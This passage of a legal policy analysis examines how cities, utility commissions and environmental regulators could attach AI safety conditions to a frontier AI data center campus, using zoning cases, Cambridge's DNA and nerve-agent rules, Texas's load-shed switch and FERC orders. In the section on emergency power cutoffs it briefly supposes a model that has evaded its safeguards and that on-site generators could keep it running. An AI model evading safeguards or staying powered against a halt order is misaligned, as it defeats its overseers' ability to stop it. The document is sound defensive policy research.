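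Courts have also stopped towns from using zoning against a business they consider harmful to society. Hempstead, New York, banned check-cashing shops from its business district, and a memorandum by the deputy town attorney called them a social evil. In *Sunrise Check Cashing v. Town of Hempstead* (2013), the state's highest court held that the ban was outside the zoning power and rejected the town's argument that it protected people from armed robbery. Courthouse News quotes the court as saying that the zoning power "is not a general police power". The memorandum's argument is much like one a speaker at a data center hearing might make against frontier AI.

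The rule still lets a city consider how someone will run a site. The UNC School of Government gives the example of a nightclub, where poor management can cause noise and fights. The city can set operating rules for any owner, but it cannot tie the permit to an owner it trusts. Some statutes also let an agency consider an applicant's past violations, as North Carolina's does for certain coastal permits. Not every court has ruled out that a user's identity could matter in some case.

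It is hard to say whether training a frontier model counts as a different use of land from storing a bank's records. Under the reasoning of the Chapel Hill case, the city would need to show that the two affect the neighborhood differently, not just that their purposes differ. It might be able to show this for power, because thousands of chips working on one training run can raise and lower their demand together. That would support a condition on electrical equipment but not one on what the model learns.

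### The Ypsilanti dispute

In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, the main dispute is over how the computers will be used. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, plan a $1.25 billion computing center there. It would start at 50 MW and might grow to 100 MW, far less power than the largest AI sites use. The university describes it as a research hub for fields such as medicine, energy and national security. Los Alamos has confirmed that its work there would include nuclear weapons research, according to Giella's *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (2026).

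The township board first asked the partners to move the project away from the Huron River. On March 31, 2026, it opposed building the center anywhere in the township. Its resolution cited nuclear weapons research and called the facility a "Tier 1" high-value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The city council of neighboring Ypsilanti called for a permanent end to the project because of possible environmental harm and the project's links to nuclear weapons modernization, according to 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*. The university disputed the target label and said that the center would not be a nuclear weapons facility or handle hazardous materials, The Sun Times News (2026) reported.

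These resolutions express opposition to weapons research, not concern about the safety of AI systems. They also had no direct legal effect on the project. Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* acknowledges that the university is exempt from its zoning, so the township had no permit to refuse.

The township turned to water and electricity instead. In April, at the board's request, the local utility authority suspended new water and sewer commitments to data centers for 12 months. *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* (404 Media) describes a legal letter the university sent the authority the day before the vote. The university argued that a utility may pause service only for reasons such as a documented capacity shortage, and that this pause singled out data centers by name. It also cited the authority's own director,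 who had confirmed that the project's 200,000 gallons a day were within the system's capacity of 8 to 10 million. By November, the university estimated that the full 100 MW center could use up to 650,000 gallons a day, still a small share of that capacity.

In August, the board paused major electrical infrastructure for 180 days so the power companies could study noise and effects on existing customers, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium*. These are ordinary local concerns, but a court that read the March resolution might doubt that they were the board's real reasons.

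On November 19, 2026, the university's regents voted 7 to 1 to approve $785 million in construction costs. The township said it would sue, according to Samilton's *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). The university has promised $5 million over five years for the surrounding area. The township officials' answer is the headline of Allnutt's *‘We don't want your community benefits’* (2026). People who object to nuclear weapons research are unlikely to accept such research in exchange for a local grant. The university plans to start construction in late 2027 and open the center in 2031. Los Alamos told Giella that it had no further obligation to the university and that the classified computing center was not in its parent agency's budget plans for future years.

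State legislators introduced a bill in June to end the university's freedom to bypass local zoning. If it passed in time to cover the project, the township could demand a permit, but would still need land-use reasons to refuse one. The most useful argument would be that the project is a high-value target, because an attack would hurt the neighbors. A city could make the same argument about a frontier AI campus that a hostile state might want to sabotage. The city would need a credible threat assessment, which could justify requiring guards, barriers and an evacuation plan, but not testing of the models.

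### Cambridge and dangerous research

Cambridge, Massachusetts, has twice regulated research because it might harm people nearby. The first time was in the 1970s, when scientists were beginning to combine DNA from different organisms and critics feared that an altered microbe could escape. The city appointed a review board that included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and an urban development scholar. None of its members had experience in biology research, according to Cambridge Day. The board heard both sides and recommended that the research continue under safety rules.

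The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which the council adopted by nine votes to none, made the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) binding on everyone in the city. The guidelines had mainly governed federally funded laboratories. Beyond those guidelines, the ordinance required laboratories to write a safety manual, train their staff, test organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among workers. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited sites. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments and allowed the city to impose fines of $200 a day and close laboratories.

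The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), whose text dates from 1993, has several features worth copying. It requires laboratories to get a permit every year, agree in writing to inspections, and pay for the committee's staff and consultants. If NIH changes its guidelines, the city's health commissioner has 60 days to act on the change before it takes effect automatically. If NIH abolishes the guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge. A city that had relied on the security standards planned under Executive Order 14141 would have needed such a clause once the order was revoked.

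The second case went to court. In 1983, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little began testing small quantities of chemical warfare agents for the Defense Department at a laboratory within several hundred feet of homes and shops. The laboratory met all federal and state standards. In March 1984, the city's health commissioner banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five of the agents until experts could study the danger. Another consulting firm and a scientific committee both judged a release unlikely but possible. The committee called the risk unacceptable in such a densely populated city, and the commissioner made the ban permanent.

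The state's highest court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). The commissioner had acted not under zoning law but under public-health statutes, which let local health boards make reasonable health regulations and prohibit activities that may harm residents. The court held that this kind of rule did not require a hearing or written findings. The company had to show that no conceivable ground supported the ban, and it could not because two expert reports left the matter open to debate. Justice Lynch dissented because he thought this test gave unelected officials too much freedom.

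The company also argued that the ban interfered with national defense. The court answered that the Defense Department could do the research elsewhere, including on its own bases, that Congress had not tried to promote private research on these chemicals, and that a contract with the department could not override a local health rule. The company warned that other cities would copy Cambridge, but the court considered this too hypothetical. A developer could make that argument with more evidence today, because many local governments are already restricting data centers. According to Kahn's *Mass. Court Upholds City Nerve Gas Ban*, the company was to stop the experiments after the ruling.

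Both Cambridge rules addressed a physical hazard that would reach the neighbors first, and the city had statutory power over public health. A frontier AI campus has some hazards of that kind, such as fuel fires and failures of AI-controlled turbines. If the developer added a biology laboratory run by its models, a city health board could follow the Cambridge precedents almost directly. The precedents would not help a city regulate the release of a dangerous model, because that hazard is not local.

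The option of moving the nerve agents elsewhere helped Cambridge in court, and moving them out of a crowded city made its residents safer. A city could also point out that an AI developer is free to train its models elsewhere, but models trained elsewhere would be just as dangerous to the city's residents.

### Imposed conditions and agreed ones

A city can ask for more if the developer agrees to the terms in a contract. In a development agreement, which many states authorize by statute, the city usually promises not to change a project's zoning rules for a fixed number of years. In return, the developer promises things the city might not have been able to demand. Stable rules are valuable to a company about to spend $15 billion on a campus.

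Agreement widens the options because the *Nollan* line of cases protects owners from demands, and an owner who trades one thing for another has had nothing taken. In *Leroy Land Development v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1991), a developer settled a dispute by agreeing to environmental measures, then later challenged them as a taking. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the developer had agreed voluntarily and received something in return.

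Saline Township, Michigan, got terms of this kind by settling a lawsuit. In September 2025, its board voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center, and the developer sued immediately. According to the AI Now Institute, the settlement limits the project to 250 acres and sets up a fund to restore the land if the data center closes. It also provides $14 million for farmland preservation, community investment and fire services. The township would have had trouble imposing a payment that large under the proportionality test, but it got the money by accepting a data center its board had voted against.

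An agreement is still subject to some legal limits. If the council refuses an ordinary permit until the developer signs, a court may treat the agreed terms as demands. The city also needs legal authority to make the contract, and it cannot use the contract to avoid federal law. In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986), the city refused to renew a taxi company's franchise unless the company settled a labor dispute. The Supreme Court held that federal labor law preempted this condition.

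AI changes so quickly that a ten-year agreement to freeze the rules, signed in 2026, could also leave a city council unable to respond to hazards that nobody has thought of yet. The agreement should let the city reopen the security terms every two years and act at any time against an immediate danger. If the council asks for too much, the developer may proceed without its approval, as Project Blue's developer did after Tucson's council rejected the project.

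A community benefits agreement is a contract between a developer and local groups, such as residents' associations and unions. The groups usually promise to support the project or not to sue. The Constitution restrains governments, not private groups, so the groups could ask a developer to pay for outside model testing or to publish the results. Normally only the signatories can enforce the agreement, and a neighborhood group may not be able to afford the lawyers or AI experts it would need. The AI Now Institute recommends making these agreements a permit condition where affected communities ask for it. That would give the city a way to enforce them, but a developer could then argue that the terms were the city's own demands and had to meet the same legal tests.

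### A draft for the 500-megawatt campus

The draft below is for the conditional use permit in the 500-megawatt example. The ratings assume that the city has home rule, that its code allows security conditions for large industrial sites, and that no state or federal statute bars local AI rules. In California, the clauses on model weights, AI incident reports and testing would face the state's bar on new local rules about catastrophic risk.

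| Draft clause | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The permit holder must give the city the name and a 24-hour contact for the owner, the operator and each tenant using more than 10 percent of the site's IT power, and must report changes within ten days. | Safe | The city needs to know whom to call and against whom to enforce. It has no say over who the tenants are. |
| The permit holder must follow a security plan for the grounds, buildings, fuel stores and the networks that control power and cooling. An independent assessor must check compliance each year and send the city a letter with the result. | Safe | The plan protects neighbors and emergency crews. |
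| The permit holder must report any fire, fuel leak, break-in or loss of control over power or cooling equipment to the fire department at once and to the city within 24 hours. | Safe | Each event could cause harm near the site. |
| No AI system may control the turbines, cooling or power switches until an independent engineer has tested it for that role and staff can override it by hand. | Probably safe | The test concerns the physical operation of the site. |
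| The operator must protect model weights stored at the site to the third of RAND's five security levels. | Doubtful | Most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. |
| The developer must send the city a copy of any AI incident report that it files under state law about a model at the site. | Doubtful | The cost is tiny, but many such incidents have nothing to do with the land. |
| An outside evaluator must test every model trained at the site before its release. | Likely void | The danger does not depend on where the developer trained the model. |
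| No training run at the site may use more than 10²⁶ operations. | Likely void | The cap controls what the developer makes, with no clear local benefit. |
| This permit is valid only while the named developer operates the site. | Likely void | It regulates the user, as in the Wegmans case. |
| If the publisher of a standard named in this permit withdraws it, the last version applies until the city adopts another. | Safe for the security plan | It follows the Cambridge ordinance and keeps the decision with the city. |
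| If a court strikes out one clause, the others remain in force. | Safe | Cambridge's 1977 ordinance had a similar clause, though a court may still ask whether the city would have issued the permit without the lost one. |

The council should leave the three clauses rated likely void out of the permit, where the developer could easily challenge them in court. The clauses on model weights, incident reports and testing could go into a development agreement instead. The testing clause would cover only models trained at the campus, name several acceptable evaluators, and require the developer to confirm that each test took place. In exchange, the city could offer ten years of stable zoning rules and a fixed timetable for building inspections. The developer must remain free to turn the offer down and still have its permit application decided on ordinary land-use grounds.

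## Electricity connections, tariffs and curtailment

Once the city has approved the land use, the developer in the 500-megawatt example still needs a power connection. The bodies that control connections have less freedom than a city council to refuse the project or bargain over terms.

### Who decides

A data center usually buys electricity as a retail customer of the local utility, and the state utility commission regulates that sale. The utility needs high-voltage lines to bring in the power, and in much of the country a regional grid operator runs those lines for many utilities. The largest operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, including the grid operators' tariffs.

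FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (June 2026), addressed to PJM, describes the limits of FERC's authority. States keep control over the terms of retail sales to large loads, which companies may make those sales, and where data centers are built. FERC has exclusive authority over how a grid operator studies requests for transmission service and over the transmission rates that pay for upgrades. FERC called itself "a creature of statute" with only the powers Congress gave it, a principle also reflected in *NAACP v. FPC*.

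Anyone proposing a safety condition should therefore normally start with the state commission. Texas is unusual because most of it has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and largely outside FERC's authority. Cities that own their electric utility are another exception, because the council or a local board often sets the rates with little state oversight. The same city could therefore write both the zoning permit and the power contract.

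### From request to energization

The developer first tells the utility where the site is, how much power it will need at its peak, and how quickly demand will grow. Many requests are speculative, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project and accept the best offer. FERC suggested that PJM charge a non-refundable fee, require larger commitments at each stage, and make applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere.

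Engineers then model the grid with the new load to check whether lines would overload, whether voltage would stay within limits, and what would happen if the whole site suddenly switched off. They list the new equipment needed and estimate its cost and construction time. FERC thought the study should take 60 to 90 days. PJM responded in November with a single one-year review that covers both large loads and new power plants, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

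If the developer accepts the result, it signs the service agreement, which sets the deposit and the conditions for curtailment. Curtailment is a cut in the customer's electricity use that the utility or grid operator orders or triggers. The utility then builds the equipment, tests the meters and protective switches, and energizes the site. The site usually increases its demand in steps over several years.

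A safety condition could be set in a tariff case or a special contract. A tariff case sets terms for a whole class of customers, and outsiders can usually ask to take part. A special contract gives one customer terms that differ from the tariff, and the utility may keep much of it confidential. Once the site has power, the developer has little reason to accept new conditions.

### The duty to serve

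A utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, the law requires it to serve anyone there who pays for power and meets the approved terms. The utility can refuse a connection that would endanger its system, and it can make a customer wait until there is enough capacity. Its managers cannot turn away an AI developer on the grounds that they think advanced models are dangerous.

Courts have also long held that a utility may not withhold service over a collateral matter, meaning one unrelated to the service. For example, a power company cannot cut off a household's electricity just because the household owes it money for a refrigerator. A developer would argue that model testing is just as unrelated to electricity.

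The closest precedents involve telephones and illegal betting. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), which concerned phone service used to spread horse-racing information, a California appeals court wrote that utilities are "not the censors of public or private morals". California regulators later allowed police to have a suspected bookmaker's phones disconnected. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the state's supreme court held that an impartial body had to find probable cause before disconnection. Unlike bookmaking at the time, training a frontier model is legal, so a utility would have even weaker grounds for cutting off an AI developer.

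Even a grid operator's power to refuse a customer for lack of generation is unsettled. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could reject large loads. FERC denied the complaint and said it was dealing with the issues in other proceedings, RTO Insider reported.

### Undue discrimination

The Federal Power Act forbids undue preferences between customers, and state utility laws have similar bans. Utilities often treat customers differently, and this is not "undue" when it reflects differences in the service, such as its size, timing, cost or financial risk.

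A utility cannot require model testing from a campus that trains frontier models while requiring nothing from one that stores bank records if both have the same effect on the grid. It can, however, require equipment that smooths demand if training makes demand jump by 200 MW within seconds, provided that it requires the same of any customer with similar swings.

The ban also weakens the case for offering developers a faster connection in exchange for stronger AI security. A utility that moved a developer up the queue for promising to protect its model weights would be favoring it for a reason unrelated to electricity. Faster connections are easier to justify for loads that agree to curtail their use, because a customer that uses less at peak times may need fewer new lines. FERC asked the public whether such loads should move through studies faster.

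A state legislature can change both rules for retail service. For instance, it could tell its commission to prioritize sites that meet a named security standard. Without such a law, a commission that tried this would probably lose in court.

### The AEP Ohio tariff on the 500-megawatt site

The AEP Ohio data center tariff shows what a commission can demand when it limits itself to protecting other customers. The utility stopped taking new data center requests in central Ohio in 2023 because it was short of transmission capacity. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms for new data centers larger than 25 MW. Each must pay for at least 85 percent of its contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if it uses less (Faivre and Cen 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). Those 12 years include a ramp-up period of up to four years. The customer must also show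 that it can pay, and it owes a fee if it leaves early.

If the 500-megawatt campus were in AEP Ohio's territory, its minimum might look like this. The ramp-up schedule and the price of $10 per kilowatt per month are assumptions.

| Year of contract | Contracted capacity | Minimum billed (85%) | Minimum charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 85 MW | $10.2 million |
| 2 | 200 MW | 170 MW | $20.4 million |
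| 3 | 300 MW | 255 MW | $30.6 million |
| 4 | 400 MW | 340 MW | $40.8 million |
| 5 to 12 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $51 million |

The developer would owe at least $510 million over the 12 years. If the campus peaked at 300 MW in year six, the developer would still pay for 425 MW, which would cost $15 million a year more than paying for 300 MW.

AEP Ohio said its list of data center requests fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW after the tariff. The tariff probably deterred speculative projects, but the figures cannot show how many serious developers also left.

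Data center companies objected that the tariff singled them out. The commission approved it anyway, because a few very large customers with uncertain plans could leave everyone else paying for unused lines. A customer class only for data centers can therefore be lawful if it is based on their effect on the power system. The same argument would not support a class for companies that train frontier models unless they posed a different financial or technical risk.

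A minimum bill does little to discourage a developer from pausing a dangerous training run, even though the developer has to pay most of the bill anyway. At the assumed price, a full month's halt would reduce the bill from $5 million to $4.25 million, while a $15 billion campus that loses its value evenly over five years costs about $250 million a month whether or not it is running. A commission could waive the minimum during an official safety halt, but that would move the cost to other customers and remove very little of the pressure to keep training.

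### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, goes beyond payment terms and covers sites with a demand of at least 75 MW. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, and report their backup generators.

For large sites connected after December 31, 2025, the utility must be able to cut the load during "firm load shed", when ERCOT orders blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. The equipment must be in place before the site connects. Certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities are exempt. Journalists and lawyers have called this provision a kill switch.

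Earlier in an emergency, if ERCOT expects a shortage and has used nearly all of its market tools, it can also direct large customers with substantial backup generation to run their generators or reduce their demand. The law also created a program in which ERCOT pays large customers that volunteer to cut back before a shortage.

### Could the same switch serve as an AI emergency stop?

The switch would be attractive for this purpose because the operator does not control it. A shutdown procedure in a permit or lease depends on the company's staff, but the utility could open the breakers even if the staff refused to stop a dangerous system or had lost control of it.

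Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT and the utilities act only in grid emergencies, so ERCOT's operators could not legally use it on the ground that a model in Abilene had evaded its safeguards. The powers FERC has in mind for PJM would have the same limit. In its June order, FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not require large customers to let PJM disconnect them remotely, at the customer's expense, when reliability was at risk. FERC gave the example of an emergency that might damage transmission equipment.

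Utilities can usually disconnect a customer immediately if the wiring is dangerous, but that rule concerns electrical hazards. A court could order a developer to stop, and a governor might be able to use disaster powers, but either order would need its own legal basis. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a halt if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

A further, physical problem is that data centers are designed to survive a loss of grid power. Batteries carry the servers for the first seconds or minutes while generators start. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that diesel generators are widely used because they are reliable and respond quickly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to leave the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, found that the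 sites had switched themselves to backup power, which kept the computers running.

Under Senate Bill 6, this counts as a success, because a customer that starts its generators has done what ERCOT asked. A 500 MW campus running on diesel would burn about 840,000 gallons a day, at roughly 70 gallons an hour for each megawatt, and would have to stop when its tanks ran dry unless trucks kept refilling them. The campus in the example has gas turbines, which could power it as long as the pipeline delivered fuel.

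The Virginia event also showed why nobody should cut off a large site without warning. When so much demand disappears, voltage and frequency rise, and operators have to bring them back down. An AI stop should reduce the load in stages, unless the danger is immediate enough to justify the risk to other customers.

A workable version would separate the decision from the switch. A statute would name the official who may order a halt, define the danger and give the developer a prompt hearing. The utility's tariff would then only say how to carry out the order. It could read:

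> When the utility receives a written order from [the named official] under [the statute], it must reduce supply to the site to the level and within the time stated in the order. While the order is in force, the customer may run on-site generation only for cooling, fire protection, security and the safe shutdown of equipment.

The second sentence of the tariff term matters as much as the first. The utility would need meters on the generators to check compliance, and the state might need legal authority to stop fuel deliveries if the operator ignored the requirement. A commission could defend the term as a rule about electricity service, because the legislature would have made the judgment about AI in the statute. The switch would add little cost if the site already had one for grid emergencies. Cutting power to one site would not stop copies of the model from running at other sites.

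### FERC's large-load rules as of December 2026

FERC has not issued a national rule for connecting large loads. On October 23, 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed it to consider one for loads above 20 MW. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to defend their tariffs or propose changes. The law firm Willkie (2026) explains that these orders set no single national tariff but give explicit guidance on what FERC expects and put the burden on each operator.

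*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The law firm White & Case notes that the orders do not cover regions without such an operator, but that FERC left the rulemaking open for them.

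The order to PJM proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that draws at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes sites that share a connection with a power plant, which FERC is handling separately. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and attributes 30 GW of that to data centers.

FERC also raised concerns about how little data PJM has on these customers once they are running. The tariff does not require hourly demand forecasts, live measurements or equipment that detects very fast changes in load. If PJM adopts such requirements, the data would help an agency confirm that a site had reduced its grid use during a shutdown drill. The data would not show which model was running, and the measurements would have to include on-site generation to show that the computers had stopped.

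PJM proposed letting new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be cut off first when the grid was short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the issue largely to the states (Society of Environmental Journalists, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

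PJM's plan failed even though it was meant to keep the power supply reliable, which is the core of a grid operator's job. A federal tariff that cut off customers because of what their AI models might do would face stronger versions of both objections. But the decision helps advocates of state action because it confirms that states have a large say in which retail customers lose power first.

FERC has been more willing to let customers choose a weaker right to power. For data centers located at power plants, it told PJM to offer a service under which the customer pays for grid power as needed and PJM does not have to supply it when the grid has no capacity, according to Mondaq. Another of the new options bars customers from switching between firm and interruptible service to exploit power market conditions, according to a July article by Willkie (2026). A developer that accepts interruptions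 in exchange for a faster connection has agreed to them only for grid reasons, so any voluntary commitment to stop for AI safety reasons would have to be made separately.

On November 16, the grid operators filed their proposals, which *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes as five sets of sweeping tariff changes. They cover PJM's one-year review, flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and cost disclosure. FERC was still considering them in early December. None concerns the safety of AI models, and the final tariffs are unlikely to address it.

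### Power allocated by type of computing

A few governments have allocated electricity according to what computers are used for. British Columbia is the clearest case. In December 2022, its cabinet directed the provincial utilities commission to suspend for 18 months the duty of BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility, to supply new cryptocurrency mines. The pause affected 21 projects that had requested a total of 1,403 MW. The government said mining used enormous amounts of power and created very few jobs.

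Conifex Timber, a forestry company that had planned to build mining sites, challenged the order in court. The sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 285 MW. Conifex argued, among other things, that the order discriminated against one kind of customer. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the pause as reasonable in 2024, and the province's Court of Appeal dismissed Conifex's appeal in 2025.

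The government won because a statute allowed the cabinet to give the commission directions. BC Hydro could not have refused to supply cryptocurrency miners only because it disliked cryptocurrency. An American state could pass a similar law, although federal law might override one aimed at AI development. The order also rested on power supply and economic benefit, which are ordinary subjects for a utility regulator. It therefore offers little support for a commission that wants to act on the danger of a technology.

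In October 2025, the province announced it would make the ban on new mining connections permanent and ration power for other computing. It set aside 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers over two years, and BC Hydro opened a competition for this power in early 2026. The criteria included economic benefits for the province, participation by First Nations, environmental performance and data sovereignty, which means keeping data under Canadian control. Mines, factories and natural gas projects did not have to compete.

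This is closer to a safety condition than anything in an American tariff. A government that can score bidders on data sovereignty could also score them on how well they protect model weights. Developers competing for scarce power would have a reason to offer more than the minimum. But the province would need someone able to judge their promises, and a way to withdraw power from a winning bidder that broke them.

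In 2018, the public utility district in Grant County, Washington, created a separate rate for "evolving industries", then mainly cryptocurrency miners. It classified an industry by risks to the utility, such as the chance that the business would collapse or that new regulation would shut it down. Miners sued, and the federal courts sided with the district. By the same reasoning, a utility could require a larger deposit from a frontier AI developer if a ban on large training runs were a real possibility, but this would protect the utility against AI regulation rather than reduce the risk from AI.

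Chinese local governments have reportedly attached conditions to electricity prices rather than to grid access. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut some large data centers' power bills by up to half. Only sites that used domestic chips qualified. Chinese chips needed an estimated 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's to produce the same output. If a site's Chinese chips used 40 percent more electricity at half the usual tariff, the site would pay about 70 percent as much for electricity as an unsubsidized site doing the same work with Nvidia chips.

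The subsidy therefore more than offset a disadvantage in electricity use. It was also easy to check, because an inspector can count chips. A discount for safer AI would have neither advantage. If the 500-megawatt campus ran at full power all year and paid $60 per megawatt-hour, its bill would be about $263 million. A 20 percent discount would save it $53 million, less than 2 percent of the campus's total cost of $3 billion a year over five years. That might pay for outside testing or better security, but it would not persuade a developer to give up a large training run. In the United States, taxpayers would also have to fund the discount or lower costs would have to justify it, since otherwise other customers could object to paying for it.

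All these programs can steer computing only within the government's jurisdiction. A miner turned away in British Columbia could look for power in Alberta or Texas. Local control was enough for a province that wanted to save its own electricity, but it would not be enough for a government worried about a dangerous model.

### When a reactor supplies the power

If a developer wants a new reactor for its campus, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether the plant would be safe and secure. It reviews the reactor's design and site, the operator's competence, the protection of nuclear material and the emergency plans. It considers a neighboring data center as far as the data center could affect the plant. It could ask, for example, about large diesel tanks near the reactor, how many workers would need to evacuate, or what would happen to the generator if a 500 MW customer suddenly disconnected.

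The Atomic Energy Act also directs the commission to consider the "common defense and security", but an argument that stolen model weights threaten both is unlikely to succeed. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court accepted that the phrase was about matters such as safeguarding nuclear material, protecting secret nuclear data and keeping reactors out of foreign control.

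The commission could examine an AI system that would help operate the reactor, just as a city could require a test before an AI system controls gas turbines. The city could not apply its own test to the reactor because Congress has reserved nuclear safety for federal regulation. If the developer replaced its turbines with a reactor, the city would have to remove the test requirement from the permit's safety clause.

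## Water, air permits and environmental review

Before the 500-megawatt campus can run, its developer also needs permission for its water use and pollution. Environmental agencies usually review these separately. *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development*, from the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), explains that the department reviews individual regulated activities, "not the project as a whole", and cannot reject a project because the public dislikes it. An official who reviews only the cooling water has little reason to ask what the computers will do.

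### Withdrawals, city service and discharges

A company that pumps water from a river or aquifer usually needs a withdrawal permit or, in most western states, a water right. The state agency asks whether enough water is available, whether the applicant will put it to a useful purpose, and whether the withdrawal would harm other users. Cooling computers would normally count as a useful purpose, as cooling a steel mill does.

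Some western statutes add a public-interest test. In *Shokal v. Dunn* (1985), a dispute over a fish farm, Idaho's supreme court read the phrase "local public interest" broadly enough to include wildlife, recreation and economic effects. The legislature later narrowed the phrase to local people's interest in effects on the public water resource. An opponent of a data center could have tried to raise AI risk under the 1985 reading, but the present definition excludes it.

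A city utility asks whether it can deliver enough water on the hottest day of the year. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compared ten U.S. sites and found that evaporative cooling at a single facility would take between 0.2 and 134 percent of the local utility's peak-day capacity. Lebanon, Indiana, expects to need six years of construction before it can fully supply a Meta campus. A utility can limit flow and timing in the service contract, and Tucson has a separate ordinance for large water users. But a utility that asked for model testing would face the objection the university raised in Ypsilanti, that a utility may withhold water only for water-related reasons.

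A discharge permit limits pollutants and heat. In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into, and that the agency has to specify what the permit holder must do. A term requiring a data center to "prevent harm" would therefore be too vague for a discharge permit, even if it meant harm to the river.

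### Section 401 of the Clean Water Act

Section 401 gives states a wider power over projects that need a federal permit. If a project may discharge into protected waters, the state must first certify that the project will comply with water-quality rules. The state can refuse or attach conditions, which become part of the federal permit. It loses this power if it does not act within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed a year.

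In *PUD No. 1 v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that once a project involves a discharge, a state may use section 401 to put conditions on the activity as a whole. The city of Tacoma and a local utility wanted to build a hydroelectric dam on the Dosewallips River. Washington required them to leave between 100 and 200 cubic feet of water per second in the river, depending on the season, to protect salmon and steelhead. The utility argued unsuccessfully that section 401 covered only what the dam discharged, not how much water it diverted.

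An advocate of AI safety conditions could cite that phrase, since training models is the campus's main activity. The statute also mentions "any other appropriate requirement of State law". But the Court wrote that the power "is not unbounded" and upheld the flow requirement because it enforced a water-quality standard. A state that wanted to require model testing would therefore have to explain how a model affects water quality.

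EPA has repeatedly changed the scope of state review. A 2020 rule limited states to the effects of the discharge itself. A 2023 rule restored review of the whole activity, but only for its effects on water quality. In January 2026, EPA proposed returning to the narrower approach. A drafter has to check which version governs a particular application, though none would support a condition requiring model testing. If an AI system controlled the valves that release cooling water into a river, either approach would probably let a state require a manual override.

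Many data centers do not need this certificate. A state-issued discharge permit is not a federal permit, and *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) reduced the number of wetlands where work requires a federal permit. The site in the 500-megawatt example has no protected wetlands, so section 401 would not apply to it.

### Florida's Senate Bill 484

As of 2025, no jurisdiction had created a water permit specifically for data centers, according to a study that Akinade and colleagues cite. Florida created one in 2026. The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis signed the law on May 7. Most of it took effect on July 1.

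The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) covers sites with an expected peak load of at least 50 MW. A water agency may not allocate water to such a site if the use would harm local water resources or local zoning and planning rules prohibit it. Otherwise, the agency must issue the permit when the applicant shows that its use is reasonable and beneficial, does not interfere with existing legal uses, and is consistent with the public interest. The agency must hold a hearing before it approves a permit. It must also require reclaimed water where a suitable supply reaches the property line and using it is feasible. Applicants for 100,000 gallons a day or more must account for every use and submit a conservation plan.

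The link to zoning gives a city's refusal more force, because the developer cannot avoid the city council by drilling its own wells. The law does not give the same force to conditions. If the council approves a data center on condition that the developer protect its model weights, a developer that breaks the condition could argue that zoning still permits the use. A city that wants the water permit to depend on a condition should write into its code that the use is prohibited until the developer has met the condition. A data center that buys all its water from the city may not need the new permit, since the utility normally holds the allocation.

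The public-interest test does not help much either. The legislature wrote that it wanted the state's water resources to be "used in the public interest", so a court following *NAACP v. FPC* would read the test as being about water.

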